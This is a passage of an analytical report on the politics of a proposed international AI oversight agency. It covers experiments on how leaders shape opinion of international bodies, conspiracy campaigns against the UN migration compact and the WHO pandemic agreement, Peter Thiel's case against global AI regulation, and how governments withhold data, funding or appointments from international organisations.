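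The book concludes that messages worked better for the IMF, the UN and the WTO than for the EU and NAFTA, which people had argued about for years and held firm views on. The article, however, lists NAFTA among the bodies where messages worked more often, so the pattern may depend on details of the analysis. If the pattern holds, opinion about a new AI agency would be unusually easy to shape, and the first politicians to describe the agency would have a considerable advantage.

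Cues from political parties had more varied effects. When Americans and Germans learned where their parties stood on questions involving the UN and NATO, the clearest changes were among American Democrats. Germans reacted less, perhaps because their two main parties had governed together and differed less on these issues. Populist voters are therefore not the only ones who take cues from their parties. Knowing more about politics did not consistently make people harder or easier to influence.

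Tone also matters, even when the facts stay the same. Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo ran an experiment for *Angry Rhetoric* in which all participants read that recent US presidents had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body. Half read that the presidents had expressed "concern" and "worries", while the other half read that they had expressed "fury" and "outrage". Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the United States should actively support the WTO.

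The angrier words lowered support by 0.12 points among 1,027 members of the public and by 0.30 points among 126 American policymakers (p < 0.05 for both). Brutger and colleagues had expected policymakers' greater knowledge to make them less susceptible, but their support fell too, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. An AI agency therefore cannot count on officials to keep supporting it if voters turn against it.

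Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly, which was also unexpected. But the text named no president, and Democrats might have responded differently to the same anger from Trump. Real examples of such anger are easy to find. Brutger and colleagues coded 982 American news items about the WTO and found that politicians' angry calls for disengagement became much more frequent from 2017, appearing in 37% of the relevant coverage in 2018.

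In most of these experiments, people receive one message, once, and hear no counterargument. In a real campaign, both sides repeat their messages for months. The experiments show that leaders can change opinion about international bodies, but they are much weaker evidence of how long the change lasts.

### When the attack comes from another country

Leaders can also help the institutions they attack. Ahn (2024), in *Foreign Leaders’ Impact on Attitudes Toward the WTO*, surveyed 2,311 South Koreans in February 2024. Some read that a foreign leader had acknowledged the WTO in neutral terms. Others read that the leader had accused it of unfairly favouring South Korea, and that the South Korean president had either stayed neutral or defended the WTO.

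When the Korean president stayed neutral, a foreign leader's attack on the WTO made it seem more legitimate and the foreign leader less likeable, whichever Korean party people supported. When the president defended the WTO, his own supporters rallied to it, but opposition supporters thought less of it. No Korean leader had joined the attack, so the president's defence alone made the WTO a party issue.

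Ahn then analysed about 8.3 million comments on YouTube news videos. After Trump complained that the WTO treated the United States unfairly compared with South Korea, commenters on both sides of Korean politics became more favourable to the WTO. After a dispute in which the Japanese and South Korean leaders attacked each other, Korean liberals became more favourable to it and conservatives became less favourable. The changes were smaller than in the survey, which is normal when people see a message alongside other news.

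Trump's rejection of AI oversight could therefore win sympathy for oversight abroad. The effect would probably be weaker than in South Korea, where the attack accused people's own country of cheating and threatened an arrangement that benefited them. Calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme" doesn't single out any country as the beneficiary, and no AI agency exists yet for anyone to lose. A prime minister who answers Trump by championing an agency also takes a risk at home. Supporters may approve, but the opposition may come to see the agency as the prime minister's project, and may well be in office when it starts work.

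### What might reduce distrust

Opening up procedures is the remedy with the strongest democratic justification. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that people care about how an international body makes decisions as well as what it achieves, and that both matter more to them than how much authority it has. But few people see the procedures themselves. They hear about them from politicians and journalists, who may not mention a reform or may describe it unfairly. In *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) observed that researchers still knew little about whether such reforms change citizens' opinions. The UN is among the bodies most open to outside groups, yet confidence in it fell for twenty years.

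Participation can also give an institution's opponents a platform. The EU introduced direct elections to the European Parliament partly to bring itself closer to voters, but these elections attract protest votes and give small parties money and publicity. De Vries and colleagues identify this as a route to success in national politics. In 2019, parties highly critical of the EU came first in Britain, France and Italy. An AI agency with elected delegates would face the same problem. Elections may still be worth having on democratic grounds, but they would not reliably make the agency popular.

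A second possibility is to rely on expertise. International bodies have long justified their authority by claiming to be neutral and competent. *Technocracy, populism, and the (de)legitimation of international organizations* (van der Veer and Meibauer, 2024) examined how national governments speak about these bodies and found no simple split between populist governments that attack them and technocratic governments that defend them. Both seem to choose their position largely for strategic reasons. If so, better evidence will not stop a government from quarrelling with an international body while it benefits from the quarrel, but it may stop once the benefits end.

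International bodies probably gain the most trust from their expertise when they use it to assess others. Dellmuth and Tallberg note that people find these bodies credible when the bodies report on other actors, such as states, but discount what they say about themselves. An AI agency might therefore gain more trust by publishing the results of a test that a company failed than by advertising its scientific staff. This advantage would disappear if people thought the agency's experts came from the company's competitors.

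International bodies can also borrow their opponents' rhetoric by presenting themselves as serving ordinary people against the powerful. Carnegie, Clark and Fan tested this approach with Twitter data and survey experiments that varied how organisations were described. They found that it could improve populists' opinion of an organisation, but only "under certain circumstances". An organisation that makes this claim about itself also faces the same disbelief as other self-praise.

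Such tactics may do harm later. Carnegie and Clark (2023), in *Perils of Populism*, describe four ways in which international bodies respond to populists, by appeasing or sidelining either the leaders or their voters. Lenders such as the IMF may attach fewer conditions to their loans, or deal with a populist government out of public view. Carnegie and Clark argue that these responses help organisations survive in the short term but often damage their legitimacy and provoke more resistance. Secret deals with a populist government are the kind of behaviour that populists accuse global elites of. Discussing the pair's 2026 book, *Global Governance Under Fire*, with the Kellogg Institute, Clark put more weight on how well the organisations adapt. Both points can be true, since an AI agency could survive by exempting its most powerful member from inspection, but the exemption would leave it with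 little to inspect.

The best-supported advice is for international bodies to have others defend them. Dellmuth and Tallberg recommend that NGOs, national governments and parties make the case for these bodies, and that they begin before an attack, because favourable messages can offset hostile ones. This advice is hard to follow where the national government is leading the attack.

### When AI companies ask for oversight

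Some of the most prominent people calling for AI oversight run the companies it would cover. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proposal for outside testing of frontier models, with the United States setting the terms for a body with international reach.

Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while most start-ups and developers who publish their models openly do not. Strict rules could therefore protect the leading companies from competition even if everyone involved wanted to make AI safer. Populists can easily adopt this charge because it is about a wealthy elite writing rules for everyone else, and outside the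 United States they can add that the elite is American.

One reply is that the proposals cover only a small class of very capable models, so most start-ups would never need a certificate. That is a fair answer for a company building an app, but less convincing for a developer about to catch up with the leaders, which would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

The companies can also point out that oversight would restrict them first. Amodei has asked for a federal agency that could block a release. But Axios reports that the US government had already stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that expects government intervention anyway may prefer predictable rules to improvised ones, so asking for regulation isn't necessarily a sacrifice.

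The better reply to the charge of capture is that people with no shares in these companies want much the same thing. The governments behind the September appeal asked for mandatory testing. Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for shared incident reporting, and he has also urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. A proposal that serves a company's interests can still be right. The charge is stronger against particular arrangements, such as an industry-funded testing body, than against oversight in general. Public funding, limits on hiring from the companies and published test results would address much of the concern.

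A dispute in November 2026 showed how quickly company chiefs can become the distrusted elite. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, declared that humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he disagreed and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Whether or not the report is accurate, a politician could now describe an advocate of international oversight as someone who wants to give human freedom to machines. No populist had to start the accusation, because the company chiefs were competing to be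 on the side of the people.

Listeners can see what company chiefs might gain by promoting oversight, just as they can when international bodies praise themselves. Organisations are more persuasive when they admit mistakes, and company chiefs may be more persuasive when they disclose a specific failure of their own products, but nobody seems to have tested this. It is also unclear who could persuade American conservatives. A Republican politician seems a better choice than a technology executive, but the party cues in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiments mainly changed the opinions of Democrats.

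## How conspiracy stories about world government spread and what answers them

Some opponents of international bodies claim that new agreements are part of a hidden plan to rule the world, as they did with the UN's Global Compact for Migration in 2018 and later with the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The two campaigns developed in much the same way. Activists gave an alarming reading to ambiguous wording in a long diplomatic text, and that reading spread online until politicians took it up. Governments then pulled out or asked for changes. Far more governments pulled out of the migration compact than the pandemic agreement, even though the compact committed them to less.

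### The campaign against the migration compact

The compact sets out 23 objectives, such as collecting better data on migration, fighting people-smuggling and making it cheaper for migrants to send money home. It describes itself as a "non-legally binding, cooperative framework", so no court can enforce it, and it reaffirms the right of states to decide their own migration policy.

Even so, some of the wording was easy to attack. Governments "commit to" each objective, an odd phrase for a non-binding document. According to one passage, they should stop funding media outlets that systematically promote intolerance towards migrants, while respecting the freedom of the media. Diplomats know how little such phrases require, but someone reading them for the first time could fairly wonder what their government had promised.

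Far-right activists claimed that the UN migration compact created a human right to migrate, made criticism of immigration a crime and took control of borders away from nations. Faith Goldy, a Canadian white nationalist, called it "The National Suicide Pact" on YouTube, according to Hope Not Hate's *The Far Right targets the UN Migration Pact*. Rebel Media, a Canadian far-right outlet, promised to reveal what "they" would not tell viewers about it.

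Drawing on researchers' analysis of social media, Cerulus and Schaart reported in Politico's *How the UN migration pact got trolled* that the UN migration compact had attracted little attention until September 2018, when a coalition of anti-Islam, far-right and neo-Nazi sympathisers began posting about it heavily. That month, Martin Sellner, an Austrian leader of the Generation Identity movement, launched a "Stop the Migration Pact" campaign. Hope Not Hate reports that he wanted to build a network of automated accounts to spread the message and to push right-wing populist parties to meet their voters' expectations. According to Guild (2019), the activists relied mainly on Twitter and YouTube and coordinated across several languages. Guild thought Austria was their easiest target because a far-right party was in its government.

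Austria withdrew at the end of October. Other governments followed, including some that had helped to negotiate the text. *Stop the Pact* (2023), a study in *Geopolitics*, compares the campaign in four countries with different kinds of government. The countries' votes at the UN that December corresponded closely to who was in office.

| Country | Government in late 2018 | Vote on the compact |
|---|---|---|
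| Austria | Conservatives with the far-right Freedom Party | Abstained |
| Italy | Five Star Movement with the far-right League | Abstained |
| Belgium | Centre-right coalition, which the nationalist N-VA left in December | In favour |
| Germany | Christian Democrats with Social Democrats | In favour |

The same campaign reached all four countries and changed policy where a party in government already wanted to oppose the compact. Four cases are too few to conclude much more.

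The dispute brought down Belgium's government. The N-VA, a Flemish nationalist party and the largest in the coalition, had earlier gone along with the compact. In early December it launched a social media campaign against the compact, with pictures of Muslim women in face veils, and withdrew it almost at once. Fox News' *Dispute over UN migration pact fractures Belgian government* reported that the party's leader, Bart De Wever, said "We made an error" and then added that the pictures were "not fake". Prime Minister Charles Michel went to Marrakech to endorse the compact anyway. The N-VA left the government, and Michel resigned on 18 December.

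The Migration Policy Institute credits far-right populists with sparking the Belgian coalition's collapse. BloombergQuint argued at the time that the compact was a pretext, because the coalition was already fragile and the N-VA wanted to campaign from opposition. Both accounts can be right, since the compact could serve as a pretext only if voters cared about it, and few Belgians had heard of it three months earlier. If the N-VA hoped to gain votes, it miscalculated. Its share fell from 20% to 16% in the May 2019 election, while the further-right Vlaams Belang's rose from under 4% to 12%.

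On 19 December 2018 the UN General Assembly endorsed the compact by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States voted against. The online campaign cannot explain all of this opposition, because the United States had left the negotiations in December 2017 and Hungary had pulled out in July 2018, before the surge in posts began. Those exits probably helped the activists, who could point to governments that had already refused.

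Some objections to the compact were reasonable. Courts and officials sometimes use non-binding texts to interpret binding laws, so a government could worry that a political promise would become legally binding. A journalist could object to ministers deciding which newspapers are intolerant. Both objections concern how people might use the text later. The claims about a right to migrate and a ban on criticism were false, because the text contains neither.

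### The campaign against the WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement after COVID-19 to improve how countries prepare for outbreaks and share vaccines. Unlike the compact, it will legally bind countries that ratify it. Opponents claimed it would let the WHO impose lockdowns and vaccinations on whole countries.

This claim had some basis in early proposals, though not mainly in the agreement itself. In a parallel negotiation over the WHO's existing health regulations, some governments proposed in 2022 to delete the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO recommendations and to have states commit to following them. Other governments rejected these proposals, but people kept sharing screenshots of them, and many posts treated the two negotiations as one. Gript, an Irish news site, reports that negotiators also dropped contested provisions from later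 drafts of the agreement after member states and lawyers criticized them. Some critics were therefore right about the drafts they had read but kept repeating their criticism after it no longer applied.

Politicians took up this claim more openly than they had the one about the compact. More than 150,000 people signed a British petition for a referendum on the agreement. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Joe Biden not to support it. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, also opposed it, and Slovakia insisted on a vote that other members had hoped to avoid.

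The negotiators answered with a clause on sovereignty. Nothing in the agreement gives the WHO "any authority to direct, order, alter or prescribe national laws or policies", according to a WHO summary published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026). The clause also names the measures people feared, which is unusual in a treaty. The WHO cannot require a country to ban or accept travellers, impose vaccination mandates or "implement lockdowns". In the adopted text, the clause covers the WHO's secretariat and its director-general.

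In committee on 19 May 2025, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against it, and eleven abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. The full World Health Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, as WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records. The absence of votes against is less impressive because the United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, and Argentina was leaving too.

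The clause did not end the misleading coverage. Cliffipedia's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* cites a Telegraph headline, "Starmer signs treaty giving WHO power to recommend lockdowns". Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, had signed nothing, because the agreement was not yet open for signature. The WHO could already recommend lockdowns, and governments could ignore its recommendations. The word "recommend" is accurate, but readers may still take the headline to mean that the WHO gained power over governments.

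As of December 2026 the agreement still has no legal force, for reasons unrelated to lockdowns. It opens for signature only after countries adopt an annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The annex would govern how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what vaccines and treatments they get in return. Governments missed their May 2026 deadline. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHA79* that developing countries wanted enforceable contracts that link access to pathogens with benefits. All WHO members backed more time, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

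The argument over the annex is reasonable. A poor country that reports a new virus wants assurance that it will not be the last to get the vaccine, while a rich country's taxpayers may ask why they should pay for doses that go abroad. People can also object to WHO advice even if they accept that it is not binding, because a government that ignores it in an emergency will face heavy criticism if people die. AI negotiators could easily repeat the mistake of agreeing on principles first and postponing decisions about who gets access to what. The September appeal promises access to every region without specifying what companies would have to share.

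### Who believes in plans for world government

Belief in a plan for world government is fairly common. In a 2013 survey of 1,247 American voters, Public Policy Polling asked whether a secretive elite with a globalist agenda was conspiring to rule the world through an authoritarian world government, and 28% said yes. About a third of Republicans and independents agreed, compared with 15% of Democrats. The poll is old, and the true figure may be lower because some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out.

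*The Elite Is Up to Something* (Castanho Silva, Vegetti and Littvay, 2017) found that Americans with populist attitudes were more likely to believe in malevolent global conspiracies. This is not surprising, since both sets of beliefs involve a corrupt elite, but most populists' complaints about international bodies do not require a secret plan.

*Conspiracy mentality and political orientation across 26 countries* (Imhoff, Zimmer et al., 2022), which drew on surveys of more than 100,000 people, found that a general tendency to see conspiracies was most common at the political extremes, especially on the far right. The tendency was also stronger among supporters of parties shut out of power, although this did not fully explain the pattern at the extremes. Winning an election should therefore normally make conspiracy stories less attractive to the winners. Stories about world government may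 be an exception because they place the real power abroad, so a sitting president can still claim to be fighting the people in charge.

### Whether corrections and warnings work

Corrections reduce belief in misinformation, but they work least well in the conditions an AI agency would face. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) combined 65 studies of attempts to correct misinformation. The average effect, expressed as a correlation where 0 means the correction did nothing, was a moderate 0.35. It fell to 0.15 for political subjects and 0.14 for real-world misinformation, compared with 0.48 for claims researchers had made up. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would be useful in a close referendum but would not change most believers' minds.

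In the same analysis, rebuttals given after people had heard misinformation (0.38) worked better than warnings given beforehand (0.16). That seems to contradict the popular advice to "prebunk" a false story before people hear it. Jolley and Douglas (2017), in *Prevention is better than cure*, found the opposite for conspiracy theories about vaccines. Arguments against the theories made people more willing to vaccinate an imaginary child only if they read the arguments before the theories. The two results may be compatible, because a brief warning that misinformation is coming gives people far fewer reasons to reject a false story than a full set of counterarguments does.

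Warnings can also reach large numbers of people cheaply. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of short videos about manipulation techniques, shown as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers became about 5 percentage points better at recognising the techniques. They were tested within about a day of seeing a video, so the result doesn't establish how long the improvement lasts, or whether people who recognise a scare tactic will reject a story they already like.

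Opponents can use the same method by warning supporters in advance about the counterarguments they will hear. Banas and Miller (2013), in *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda*, gave people counterarguments before showing them a film claiming that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. These made viewers more resistant to the film, but less so if the researchers had first warned them that someone would try to influence them in this way. A politician who tells supporters to expect "fact-checks" from globalists is giving that kind of warning.

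Long, personal conversations produce the largest lasting reduction in conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with an AI chatbot, which responded to the evidence each person gave. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* reports that belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. However, these participants had agreed to take part in a study. People who think that AI companies want a world government are unlikely to let one of those companies' chatbots change their minds.

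*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies and found that most interventions did not work. The most effective ones taught people to think critically or analytically. An international body cannot teach a whole electorate to do that, but it can publish counterarguments to conspiracy stories it expects along with its first draft, before anyone else explains the draft to the public.

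### Peter Thiel's argument about world government

The best-known argument that global AI regulation is a route to tyranny comes from Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, takes power before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes his prediction that this century's Antichrist will be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel called the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

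It sounds like a conspiracy story, but it isn't quite one. Thiel thinks that these people are helping to build a tyranny without meaning to, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. No secret meeting is necessary. The reasoning also works without the theology, and Thiel had set most of it out in an October 2024 interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II*:

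1. Technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI make people afraid that humanity will destroy itself.
2. The obvious remedy is a world authority with very effective policing, which Bostrom has discussed in a paper on dangerous inventions.
3. To stop anyone from building dangerous AI, the authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. Nobody could check such an authority or escape from it, because no place would lie outside its reach.
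5. Frightened people would accept it anyway, since the alternative on offer is extinction.

Thiel also doubts that subsidiarity would keep such an authority in check. He argues that if people treat a danger as absolute, every decision about it moves to the top. A city council, for example, will never have a say in nuclear weapons. Thiel expects a society without technological progress to become poorer in spirit and more authoritarian, as people fight over a fixed amount of wealth. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the premise that AI is the only likely source of rapid progress in the near future and concludes that people should accept more risk from it.

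Thiel gave the lectures again in Rome in March 2026, and in July he published a second essay on the theme with Sam Wolfe in *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. Lichtenberg summarises the essay's Antichrist as an administrator who talks about safety, ethics and global coordination. Extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) mention a Russian tale, also a favourite of the future Pope Benedict XVI, in which the Antichrist has a doctorate in theology. Populists who distrust experts would recognise an Antichrist who is an administrator or a scholar.

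### Replies to Thiel

The fear of unchecked power is serious, and the third step of the argument deserves the most scrutiny. Whether overseeing AI requires watching everybody depends on how many people can build a dangerous model. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are few, expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors can check them without reading anyone's keystrokes. If algorithms improve until a dangerous model can run on ordinary computers, this reply fails, and governments would face something closer to the choice Thiel describes. Anyone who wants to avoid a surveillance state therefore has a reason to favour limited controls now, while there are few places to inspect.

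The fourth step is true of a world state but not of a treaty, which governments can leave. This freedom protects against tyranny, but it is also the main weakness of AI oversight, because a treaty may not prevent a catastrophe in the United States or China if either country can leave it.

Tyranny does not need a world government. Reason notes that Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's own surveillance technology. A national government or a company with far better AI than anyone else could also escape outside checks. Thiel partly accepts this, describing the United States as the most likely centre of both a one-world state and resistance to it. But if unchecked power is the problem, the argument supports some outside check on whoever controls the most capable AI.

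History is also less bleak than the argument suggests. The Hoover interview included a clip from a 1946 film about atomic weapons that offered viewers "one world or none". In the eighty years since, the world has had arms control treaties, inspections, deterrence and a good deal of luck, but neither a world government nor a nuclear war. That record shows that the two extremes were not the only possibilities, though it doesn't prove that AI will go as well.

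Thiel wants people to look for such a third way. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both dangers, but much more about world government, because "no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to study a risk, but it does not make the risk larger. The claim of neglect is also harder to defend now that an American president has denounced global control of AI before the UN General Assembly.

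Lichtenberg raises two further objections. The first is that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments, which justifies checking the argument carefully but not rejecting it. The second, more damaging objection is that if supporters of regulation serve the Antichrist, even unknowingly, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. Thiel's practical advice does not require talk of the Antichrist. In the Hoover interview, Thiel recommended having people who don't believe in free trade negotiate trade treaties, because they will pay attention to the details and hold out for better terms. AI negotiators could follow this advice by including committed sceptics of international bodies in their delegations.

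### The language of global control in American politics

In 2026 similar language came from the White House. On 14 September Trump claimed that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI data centres, according to a headline linked from AFP's report on his UN speech. He gave that speech eight days later and attacked a "globalist scheme" in it. Conservative media repeated the phrase within hours. Revell (2026), in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, kept it in quotation marks for Fox Business. On RedState, the headline of Clark (2026), in *Trump*, was "Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'", which turned Trump's attack on a scheme into a contest with a group of people.

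There is no good evidence that Trump took the idea from Thiel. The two men have long been allies, and Michael Kratsios, who has presented the American position at the UN, used to work for Thiel's investment firm. But American politicians complained about globalists long before anyone proposed regulating AI, and Trump's speech did not mention the Antichrist or surveillance.

The order of events also differed from 2018, when activists spent weeks pressing politicians to oppose the migration compact. With AI, the president made the accusation one day after the appeal appeared, when the only text was a request to "explore" an institution. Advance warnings are unlikely to work against an opponent who moves this fast, and Republican voters have heard the alarming version first, from a leader they trust. In most other countries, few people have heard any version, so there is still time to explain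 the proposal before someone attacks it.

### Whether disclaimers and narrow mandates help

The migration compact is strong evidence that a disclaimer cannot prevent a campaign. It stated that it was not binding and that states kept control of their migration policy, but activists still attacked it as a surrender of sovereignty. The Global Compact on Refugees, a UN text from the same month, was also non-binding, yet the General Assembly adopted it by 181 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Legal form cannot explain the difference, because it was nearly the same for both texts, and activists had chosen to campaign against the migration compact.

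A disclaimer can still help governments that want to stay in an agreement. If a journalist asks a minister about WHO lockdowns, the minister can read out a sentence that specifically rules them out. The migration compact had only a general statement about sovereignty, so each minister had to explain how the right to set migration policy was compatible with 23 commitments. This may partly explain why the Pandemic Agreement kept more support, but the cases differ in too many ways to be sure. Immigration divides European parties more than vaccine-sharing does, and the most hostile government had left the negotiations before the WHO's members voted.

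Including such a clause early probably helps too. The WHO clause responded to a fear that had been spreading for years, and by then many people had stopped reading drafts. An AI agreement could address the likely fears in its first public version by stating that the agency may not read people's private conversations with AI models, decide what models may say about politics, or inspect computers below a certain size. Supporters could then show in one sentence that Thiel's warning about keystrokes contradicts the text.

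A disclaimer works only if it is true. The WHO could promise not to order anyone to do anything because its members had never given it that power. An inspection agency with real authority could not make the same promise, and its opponents would be right to call it dishonest if it tried. Limiting the agency's powers is more reliable than describing them modestly, since opponents then have to invent a threat instead of exaggerating one. But a limit based on computer size will need revising as smaller machines become more capable, and each revision will look like the expansion that critics predicted. Requiring national legislatures to approve each revision would help answer that charge.

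## How governments leave, starve or obstruct international bodies, and which bodies survive

Leaving an international body gets the most attention, but a hostile government can do a lot of damage while still a member. It can send less information, stop paying, or block appointments the body needs to work. Few voters notice any of this, and a later government can reverse most of it.

### Withholding information

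Most international bodies rely on their members for data, because governments rarely let foreign staff collect it. *Global Governance under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024) tests whether populist governments supply less scientific data than others, and suggests two reasons they might. Populists often cut scientific agencies or fill them with loyalists, which leaves less data to send. Some also withhold data on purpose, because they resent foreign experts who would use it to judge them. A senior official at one energy and environment organisation told the researchers that getting data from such governments was like "pulling teeth".

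The researchers took 252 World Bank indicators on health, energy and the environment and counted how many were missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. They compared countries' reporting under populist and other leaders, controlling for factors such as democracy, income and right-wing ideology. When a populist took office, missing data rose by about 7% of a standard deviation, or three to four indicators.

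The effect is small, but the details fit the explanation. Gaps grew in the figures governments report directly but did not change significantly in those that other organisations estimate. Populism also made no difference to non-scientific data, most of which is economic. Reporting tended to recover within three years of a populist leaving office, although a simple before-and-after comparison of departures had only 33 observations and was inconclusive.

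The data that populist governments did send was less accurate. Carnegie and colleagues compared the greenhouse gas emissions that developed countries reported to the UN with independent estimates, and found that the gap was about 25% larger under populists. The errors went in both directions, which suggests that weakened agencies were a more likely cause than deliberate under-reporting.

This evidence is observational, so other changes that came with populist governments could explain part of the pattern. In a simple comparison, countries with populist governments were missing less of the data (54%) than other countries (59%), because many populists governed richer countries, which report more anyway.

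An AI regime that relied on national incident reports would be more exposed to this problem than the World Bank is. If a government fails to report that a model deceived its testers, the record looks the same as if nothing had happened, whereas a missing figure for hospital beds leaves a visible gap in the table. Outsiders also cannot estimate incidents inside a company's laboratory the way scientists can estimate a country's emissions. The safest remedy is to collect reports from several sources, including companies, independent evaluators and victims, so that one government's silence does not hide an incident.

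Even a government that wants to report honestly may not know enough to do so. Kahler (2026) argues in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* that strongman leaders replace experienced officials with loyalists, who have good reason to tell them only what they want to hear. An AI institute with new political appointees might keep sending reports long after losing the staff who could recognise a serious incident.

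A government can also refuse to be reviewed. The UN Human Rights Council examines the record of each of the 193 UN members every four to five years. The United States missed its review in November 2025, and the council postponed it for a year in the hope that Washington would reconsider. The United States refused again in November 2026, becoming the first country to avoid a review entirely (Keaten, 2026, *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human*). The council says a review cannot go ahead unless the country takes part. Any system in which states review one another's AI oversight should let a review continue without the country concerned, using whatever evidence others can provide.

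### Withholding money

The United States has cut its payments to international bodies far more than its memberships. In the 2024 fiscal year, it budgeted about $4 billion in core funding, mostly membership dues, for 74 organisations. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for about $1 billion for 25 organisations, according to the Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support*. Core funding excludes voluntary payments for particular projects, which are larger in total. By the think tank's count, all recorded US commitments to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025.

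Congress restrained the administration somewhat. In early 2026 Congress looked set to provide $1.7 billion in the State Department's accounts for international organisations, compared with the $0.3 billion the administration had requested. But a president might not spend the money Congress approves.

Cutting funds has political advantages over leaving, because a member that stops paying can often keep its seat and vote for some time and can offer to pay again in return for concessions. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to this pressure if one country provided much of its budget. It would need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire, so it could not easily wait for late dues.

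### Blocking appointments

The United States disabled the WTO's appeals body without leaving the organisation. The body needs three judges to hear a case, and every appointment requires consensus. The United States blocked appointments under both Republican and Democratic presidents, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear any appeal. A government that loses a case can still appeal, and because the body cannot hear the appeal, the original ruling has no legal force.

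The European Union and other members responded in 2020 by creating a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants agree to take their appeals to arbitrators. In a podcast for Good Authority, Allison Carnegie and Richard Clark discussed it as an example of how institutions work around an obstructive member. The arrangement preserves appeals between the countries that joined, but it cannot settle a dispute with the United States, which caused the problem and did not join.

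An AI agency could avoid the same fate by letting a majority of members appoint its director and senior inspectors, or by letting officials stay until members agree on their successors. Majority appointment is a form of pooling, however, and a populist could object that foreign governments had chosen the people who inspect American companies. Letting officials stay is less provocative and removes most of the incentive to block their successors.

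### When governments leave

States leave international organisations much less often than recent news suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914, or fewer than five a year on average. The research covers 534 organisations and 198 states (United Nations University, *Exit from International Organizations*). It also counts suspension, in which other members push a state out, as exit (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*, 2026), so the total may include some involuntary departures.

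They conclude that withdrawals are typically strategic, costly and temporary, and that governments often use them to seek changes in an organisation. One strategic example involved the Universal Postal Union, which sets what national post offices pay one another to deliver foreign mail. American officials complained that its rates made small parcels from China too cheap to send, and in 2018 the first Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave. A year later, members agreed to let the United States set its own rates, and it stayed.

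A government that leaves an international body may later rejoin it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. A four-year absence does limited harm to the protection of ancient monuments, but it could do more harm to AI oversight because several generations of models could appear in that time.

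Governments threaten to leave international bodies more often than they leave. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and just over 50 exits.

Populism and nationalism, the usual explanations for exit, do not explain most of the historical record. A statistical study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas of almost 200 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014 found that geopolitics was the main driver. A state was more likely to leave when its foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when another state had already left. Choi (2022) later found that nationalism did play an important part, so the question remains open. In the United States, Democratic presidents announced seven withdrawals between 1945 and 2022 and Republican presidents announced six, according to *Public support for withdrawal from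 international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). Many of these involved bodies that few voters had heard of, such as the International Rubber Study Group.

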